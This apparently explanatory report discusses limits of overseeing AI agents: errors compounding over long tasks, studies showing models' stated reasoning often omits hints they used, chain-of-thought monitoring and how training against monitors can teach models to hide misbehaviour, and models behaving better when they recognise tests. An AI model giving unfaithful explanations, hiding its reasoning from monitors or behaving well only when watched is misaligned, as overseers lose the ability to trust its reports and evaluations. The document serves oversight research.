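Language models have an extra reason to make mistakes when working alone, because they read their own earlier output. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number for each, then one word per turn, and asked for a running total. The best model in their first test was nearly perfect on the first turn, but after 15 turns fewer than half of its runs were free of mistakes. The researchers then edited the record of earlier turns. The more wrong totals they inserted, the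 less accurate the model was at turn 100, even though they scored each addition separately. Larger models had the same problem. Models that reason before answering mostly did not, and one, GPT-5, could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn.

Current agents usually reason before they act, so this weakness may matter less than it did. Where it remains, a person who corrects a wrong step also keeps the error from affecting later steps, so the agent's accuracy under supervision will overstate its accuracy without supervision.

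### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

A person who approves a line of reasoning usually assumes that the model's answer or action depends on it. Researchers call stated reasoning *faithful* when it reflects what produced the answer. Faithfulness matters when people approve an action because of the explanation, or take sound explanations as evidence that the model will behave well later. Someone who approves a shell command can ignore faithfulness, because the command is exactly what will run.

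Researchers commonly test whether a model's reasoning is faithful by asking it a multiple-choice question, then asking again with a hint that suggests an answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably influenced it, and they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models mentioned the hints they used in only 1% to 20% of cases. It also cites Young (2026), who measured faithfulness between 39.7% and 89.9% in 12 open models. Among those models, training method predicted faithfulness better than model size did.

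How often a model admits to using a hint also depends on the kind of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers with 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2%. Supervisors have more need to know about the helpful hints, because one might be a leaked answer, and a model that uses it without mentioning it will produce a correct result with reasoning that looks sound.

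Other tests corrupt a step in the reasoning and check whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the answer probably did not depend on that step. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites one such study, which found that steps stopped affecting the answer about 70% to 85% of the way through. A person who checks the last part of a long argument may therefore be checking text that the model wrote after its answer was already fixed.

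These percentages measure different things, so they can't be averaged into one figure for how honest models are. They show that a sound explanation is weak evidence about what caused an answer, at least when the model could have reached it without writing anything down. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a 2025 position paper, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues argued that on harder tasks with many steps, a model has to use its written reasoning as working memory, so a plan to do something complicated and harmful is likely to appear there. A model can notice a hint without writing out its reasoning, so it can easily leave the hint out.

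Korbak and colleagues saw reading models' reasoning as a useful but imperfect way to detect misbehaviour, to be used alongside other checks. They also thought developers could easily lose it by switching to models that reason without words, or through training that makes the text less readable. They asked developers to measure how well monitors can read each new model's reasoning, and to consider the result when deciding how to train and release the model. Training a model against a monitor can also teach the model to hide misbehaviour instead of to stop misbehaving.

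A monitor that works well gives people a chance to notice that reasoning they would have rejected has reappeared, but it does not make the reasoning sound. It also helps only while a person or program is still reading the reasoning.

### When a model knows that it is being tested

Measuring an agent's conduct means observing it, so if the agent behaves better when it believes someone is watching, the measurements will be too favourable.

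Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the runs it recognises as tests and in 5% of all other runs. If it recognises half of a developer's tests, the developer will measure a rate of 3%. If its successor behaves the same way but recognises 90% of the tests, the measured rate will fall to 1.4%, although the rate in real work will still be 5%.

A low rate of misbehaviour in tests therefore does not by itself show that a model rarely misbehaves elsewhere. A model that shows signs of recognising a test may still behave as it would have otherwise. To find out whether recognising tests changes the model's behaviour, a developer could compare how it behaves in tests it recognises and in similar tests it doesn't, or review a sample of its ordinary work.
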